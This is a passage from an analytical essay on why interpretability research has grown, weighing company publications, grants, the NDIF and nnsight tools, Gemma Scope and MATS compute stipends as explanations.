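Mechanistic interpretability was the second-largest topic, but Delaney and colleagues attribute 12 of its papers to one company, Anthropic. Their text puts the topic's total at 17 papers, while their table implies 19. They suggest that Anthropic's emphasis may reflect its own values and history more than incentives shared by the industry.

Companies have some reasons to pay for interpretability research. Impressive work can attract technical staff, and a better understanding of models may help companies build more useful ones. But the incentives are mixed, because better methods could help a company comply with rules that require explainable decisions, or could encourage governments to pass those rules sooner. Improving human feedback has a more immediate commercial benefit because it makes chatbots more helpful.

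The 24% probably overstates interpretability's share of company safety research. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively safe to publish, while a paper on making models robust might help attackers. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep work on human feedback private. However, the search would have missed interpretability papers that the companies' websites did not link and whose titles lacked certain keywords.

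Company staff wrote too few papers to account directly for most of the growth. The arXiv search in *Genealogy* found 206 interpretability preprints in 2022 and 2023. Even if all 19 company papers had appeared on arXiv in those two years, they would have been only 9% of that total. But Delaney and colleagues counted arXiv papers only if the first author worked for one of the companies, and company researchers often contribute to papers led by others. In the Tracker, for example, Google DeepMind led 42 of the 107 safety papers its staff helped write.

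A few influential papers may contribute more to growth than their number suggests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety and reliability research than leading universities. But the companies' lead came mainly from research on aligning and testing models, and it doesn't show that their interpretability papers drew more newcomers than their other papers did.

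Changes in staffing would be better evidence, because a shift that is small for a company can be large for the field. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies. In a company of 4,000 people, moving 1% of staff to interpretability would add 40 researchers. Companies would have to publish yearly headcounts by topic before anyone could compare such moves with the growth in papers.

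Company salaries also affect where other funders can add the most. Delaney and colleagues warn that grantmakers may duplicate work if they ignore what companies are likely to do. They identify deliberately misaligned models, multi-agent safety and safety by design as areas likely to progress slowly without outside money. Interpretability isn't on that list, but they point out that universities may be especially well suited to it, because researchers don't need the largest models and can publish the results easily.

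### Money that works through tools

Some funding supports interpretability by making experiments cheaper. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets nnsight users study large open models on remote computers. Adding this award to the grants in *Genealogy* would reduce interpretability's gap from 37-fold to about fourfold.

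If NDIF has drawn people into the topic, their papers should mostly be about models too large for their own computers. A rise in papers on GPT-2, which runs on a laptop, would have to come from something else. If NDIF published its monthly user count and the models users requested, an analyst could also check whether newcomers used the service before writing their first interpretability paper.

The same person can receive both research grants and money for tools. David Bau, who leads NDIF, was also one of the five interpretability researchers named in Open Philanthropy's earlier program. A paper from Bau's group might credit both funders and use nnsight, so its acknowledgments would not show which support mattered most.

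Open Philanthropy's $737,000 grant is also mixed. Over two years, it pays for interpretability research, open course materials and a mentoring program. The research is a direct result of the grant, but a student in another country who reads the free course would appear to be an unfunded newcomer.

Maintaining a widely used tool can cost little. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only two people at Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. At an assumed $200,000 each, their salaries would total $400,000 a year. *Genealogy* records money by funder and topic but doesn't list recipients separately, so it doesn't show how much went to tool makers.

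Companies' free releases do not appear in grant records. The computing for the whole Gemma Scope set would have cost roughly half a million dollars at the training speed and price assumed earlier for a single sparse autoencoder. That is about half the total value of the interpretability grants in *Genealogy*. The estimate excludes the salaries of the people who built the set and the cost of the Gemma models.

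*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* reports that each MATS fellow receives $12,000 of computing, which has a similar effect for a smaller group. For the 120 fellows of summer 2026, that would total $1.44 million. If 26% of them worked on interpretability, the share that MATS's co-director gave for an earlier cohort, the topic would receive about $370,000 of computing from one cohort. A grant database would record this as money for training, although the fellows could spend it on the same experiments that freely available sparse autoencoders make cheaper.
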